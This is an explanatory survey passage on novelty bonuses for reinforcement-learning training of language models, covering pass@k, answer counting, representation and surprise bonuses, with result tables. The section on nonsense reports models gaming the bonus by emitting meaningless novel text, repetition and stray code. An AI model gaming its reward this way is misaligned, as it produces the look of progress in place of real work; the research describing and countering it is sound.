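Researchers distinguish pass@1, the probability that a single answer is correct, from pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each with a probability of 20%. The first model's pass@1 and pass@32 are both 50%. The second model's pass@1 is 20%, but its pass@32 is 99.9%. Pass@k matters most when something, such as a proof checker, can pick out the correct answer.

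Compared with the base model, ordinary training tends to raise pass@1 but lower pass@k for large k. A novelty bonus is meant to prevent that drop, and ideally to raise pass@1 too by helping the model find better solutions.

### Counting final answers

There are far too many possible chains of reasoning to count, but Song and colleagues found that the base models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average, even over many attempts. They therefore count only those, with the bonus

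min(1, 1/√N(x, a))

where N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given answer a to problem x.

This bonus helped the models solve more training problems but did not reliably improve their test scores. Its 1/√N form suits rewards that vary at random, but the checker always gives the same verdict on an answer, so the model has no need to try a wrong one again. Song and colleagues suspect that repeating wrong answers hurt the models' ability to generalize. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for answers the model has given fewer than four times and negative for those it has given more than four times.

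They also tested a penalty for repeating an answer within the same group, regardless of that answer's history. The table gives scores at the end of training on 3,840 problems of medium difficulty, averaged over four sets of competition mathematics problems and three runs. The models are the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama and the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, both of which are open model families.

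| Bonus | Llama, pass@1 | Llama, pass@32 | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 36.2% | 39.9% | 58.0% |
| Count | 20.8% | 38.8% | 39.2% | 58.0% |
| Count minus a constant | 24.2% | 39.3% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| Penalty for repeats | 22.7% | 41.0% | 41.2% | 59.4% |

Counts over the whole of training raised pass@1 the most, and the penalty within a group raised pass@32 the most. Part of the benefit came from preventing a late decline. Without a bonus, Llama's pass@32 peaked at 47.4% and then fell to 36.2%, so stopping earlier could have preserved more variety than any of the bonuses did. But its best pass@1 without a bonus was 21.8%, so stopping earlier would not explain the improvement in pass@1.

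### Counting reasoning

Two models can reach the same final answer by different methods, so other bonuses try to measure how unusual the reasoning is. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried the hashing method of Tang and colleagues on numerical summaries of whole answers. Most answers were given the same few hash codes, so the counts barely distinguished them.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, instead estimate a count at each token with a second network. Every time a state occurs, they label it with 20 random coin flips, each +1 or −1, and train the network to predict the labels. As in the method of Fang and colleagues, the best prediction is an average of random draws, and here its mean square after n visits is about 1/n. The bonus for an answer of length l is

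√[(1/l)·Σ ‖f(sᵢ)‖²/20]

where f is the network's prediction and the sum runs over selected tokens with high estimates.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, need no extra network. They average the model's own internal activations over an answer to get a list of numbers h, and compare the answers in a group with the bonus

β·hᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

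The sum runs over all the answers in the group, and λ is a small constant. Suppose a group has four answer vectors of length 1, three pointing in the same direction and the fourth at right angles to them. With λ = 0.1, each of the three gets a bonus of 1/3.1, or 0.32, before weighting, while the fourth gets 1/1.1, or 0.91. The formula works like a count of similar answers, but the count restarts with every batch.

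They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems. The bonus preserved or improved pass@k for large k, where plain GRPO fell below the base model, but slightly reduced it for small k. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions, the model trained with the bonus did as well in 80 attempts as the model trained without it did in 256.

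### Paying for surprise

Dai and colleagues use the model's own surprise at what it has written. For an answer of T tokens, the bonus is

B = −(1/T)·Σ log π(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

where q is the problem and π is the probability the model gave each token oₜ. They add it to the reward r as

r + β·min(|r|/κ, α·B)

The constant α scales the bonus, and κ caps it at a fraction of the reward. The bonus is larger when the model draws an unlikely token, whereas an entropy bonus would be the same whichever token the model drew. A wrong answer therefore loses more if the model was confident in it.

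The table compares the surprise bonus on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and the coin-flip bonus on a Qwen model with 7 billion. Both groups trained with GRPO, and k was 16 for the surprise bonus and 256 for the coin-flip bonus.

| Bonus | AIME year | Pass@1 without | Pass@1 with | Pass@k without | Pass@k with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 2024 | 20.8% | 23.3% | 41.9% | 48.5% |
| Surprise | 2025 | 21.0% | 23.5% | 39.2% | 42.5% |
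| Coin flips | 2024 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Coin flips | 2025 | 11.2% | 13.4% | 50.0% | 60.0% |

All the scores rose, but each exam has only 30 questions, so the increase from 76.7% to 80% is one more correct answer. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the surprise bonus raised the average score over four benchmarks from 48.2 to 50.6. When they kept β constant instead of lowering it during training, the average stayed at 48.2.

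In a test outside mathematics, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama to write database queries. On databases outside the training data, GRPO raised the score for a single answer from 69.0% to 74.7%, and the bonus raised it further to 78.0%. But GRPO also lowered pass@16 from 94.6% to 82.9%, and the bonus raised it only to 85.6%, so most of the lost variety was not recovered.

### Nonsense is also new

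Almost any random string of characters is new, so a novelty bonus can reward meaningless text. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* reports that giving an RND bonus for every answer made training unstable, because the model could get more reward by producing "novel garbage". Zhang and colleagues had to filter out pointless repetition, irrelevant program code and rare characters that the model wrote only because the bonus rewarded them. Song and colleagues exclude the final answer's tokens from the update to prevent the model from getting the bonus by keeping its reasoning and changing only the answer.

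A common safeguard is to give the bonus only to correct answers. *ExTra* (2026) rewards a correct answer for differing from the most similar correct answer found earlier. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) rewards a correct answer to which a frozen copy of the model assigns low probability. Because the copy is frozen, the standard for what counts as unusual stays the same during training.

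With this safeguard, a novelty bonus no longer serves its original purpose of guiding the agent before it has found any reward. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, none earns a bonus, and the model still learns nothing from that problem. Zhang and colleagues' cap has the same effect, because it limits the bonus to a fraction of the advantage, which is zero when every answer is wrong. Such bonuses can keep a model from settling on one successful method, and that variety may help it with other problems, but they cannot reward progress toward a first success. *ExTra* handles problems with no correct answer in the group with a separate technique, which regenerates answers from a given beginning.

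GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also magnify a bonus. Suppose all eight answers are correct and four of them earn a bonus of 0.01. After the division, those four have an advantage of +1 and the others have −1, as if those others had been wrong. *ExTra* and *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) therefore add the bonus after the division.

Even a bonus given only for correct answers can damage a model. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, adding such a bonus directly to the reward made the model's answers more varied, but it slightly hurt performance in mathematics and also hurt performance on general-knowledge tests. The reward covers only mathematics, so training cannot detect or repair the loss of other knowledge.

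Like Never Give Up, their remedy uses separate policies, but it puts them in separate networks. An explorer trains with the bonus, and a filter keeps its correct answers, except those that are too long or repetitive. A second model, the student, learns to imitate at most 500 of these answers per round and then trains on correctness alone. In tests on three models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, the student had higher average accuracy and higher pass@k, for k up to 64, than a model given ordinary training for four times as many steps.

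### Is this curiosity?

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber (2026), argue that most of these methods should not be called curiosity. In their view, a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions as it acts, and chooses actions from which it expects to learn. Dai and colleagues' bonus measures only how unusual the model's own text is.

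The objection matters less for a mathematics problem, where the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token. A forward model would predict that state perfectly, so a bonus like ICM's would always be zero. The only uncertainty is whether the checker will accept the answer. But an agent that searches the web or runs programs faces an environment it cannot fully predict, and producing varied text is a poor substitute for learning how that environment works.

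There is less evidence on language-model agents. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave a document-search agent a bonus for retrieving a set of passages that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. An agent trained on the task's reward alone improved more, but a computer fault had stopped the run with the bonus at 700 of 1,000 steps, so the comparison is only indicative. The untrained model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem, which left the bonus little to add. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) instead penalizes steps that bring no new information. The method of counting final answers does not transfer to agents that must act in many steps, according to *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026).

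### Larger models and the leading laboratories

The successful training experiments above used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the gains would persist in much larger ones. Tuyls and colleagues got an encouraging result when they used their measure only to choose a varied subset of answers, without training. This didn't help, or did harm, with a model of half a billion parameters, but it almost always helped with one of 32 billion, perhaps because stronger models represent differences between answers more accurately. They left training with more computation to future work.

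Bonuses may also be harder to use on tasks where no program can check the answers, because developers cannot limit the bonus to correct answers. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adapts the bonus of Tuyls and colleagues to such tasks, with a weight of 0.1.

Researchers at Meta, Microsoft and Tencent have published papers on these bonuses, including those by Song, Tuyls, Dai and Zhang and their colleagues. These papers describe experiments on openly available models, not the training of a commercial product. It is unknown whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind uses novelty bonuses to train the models it releases.
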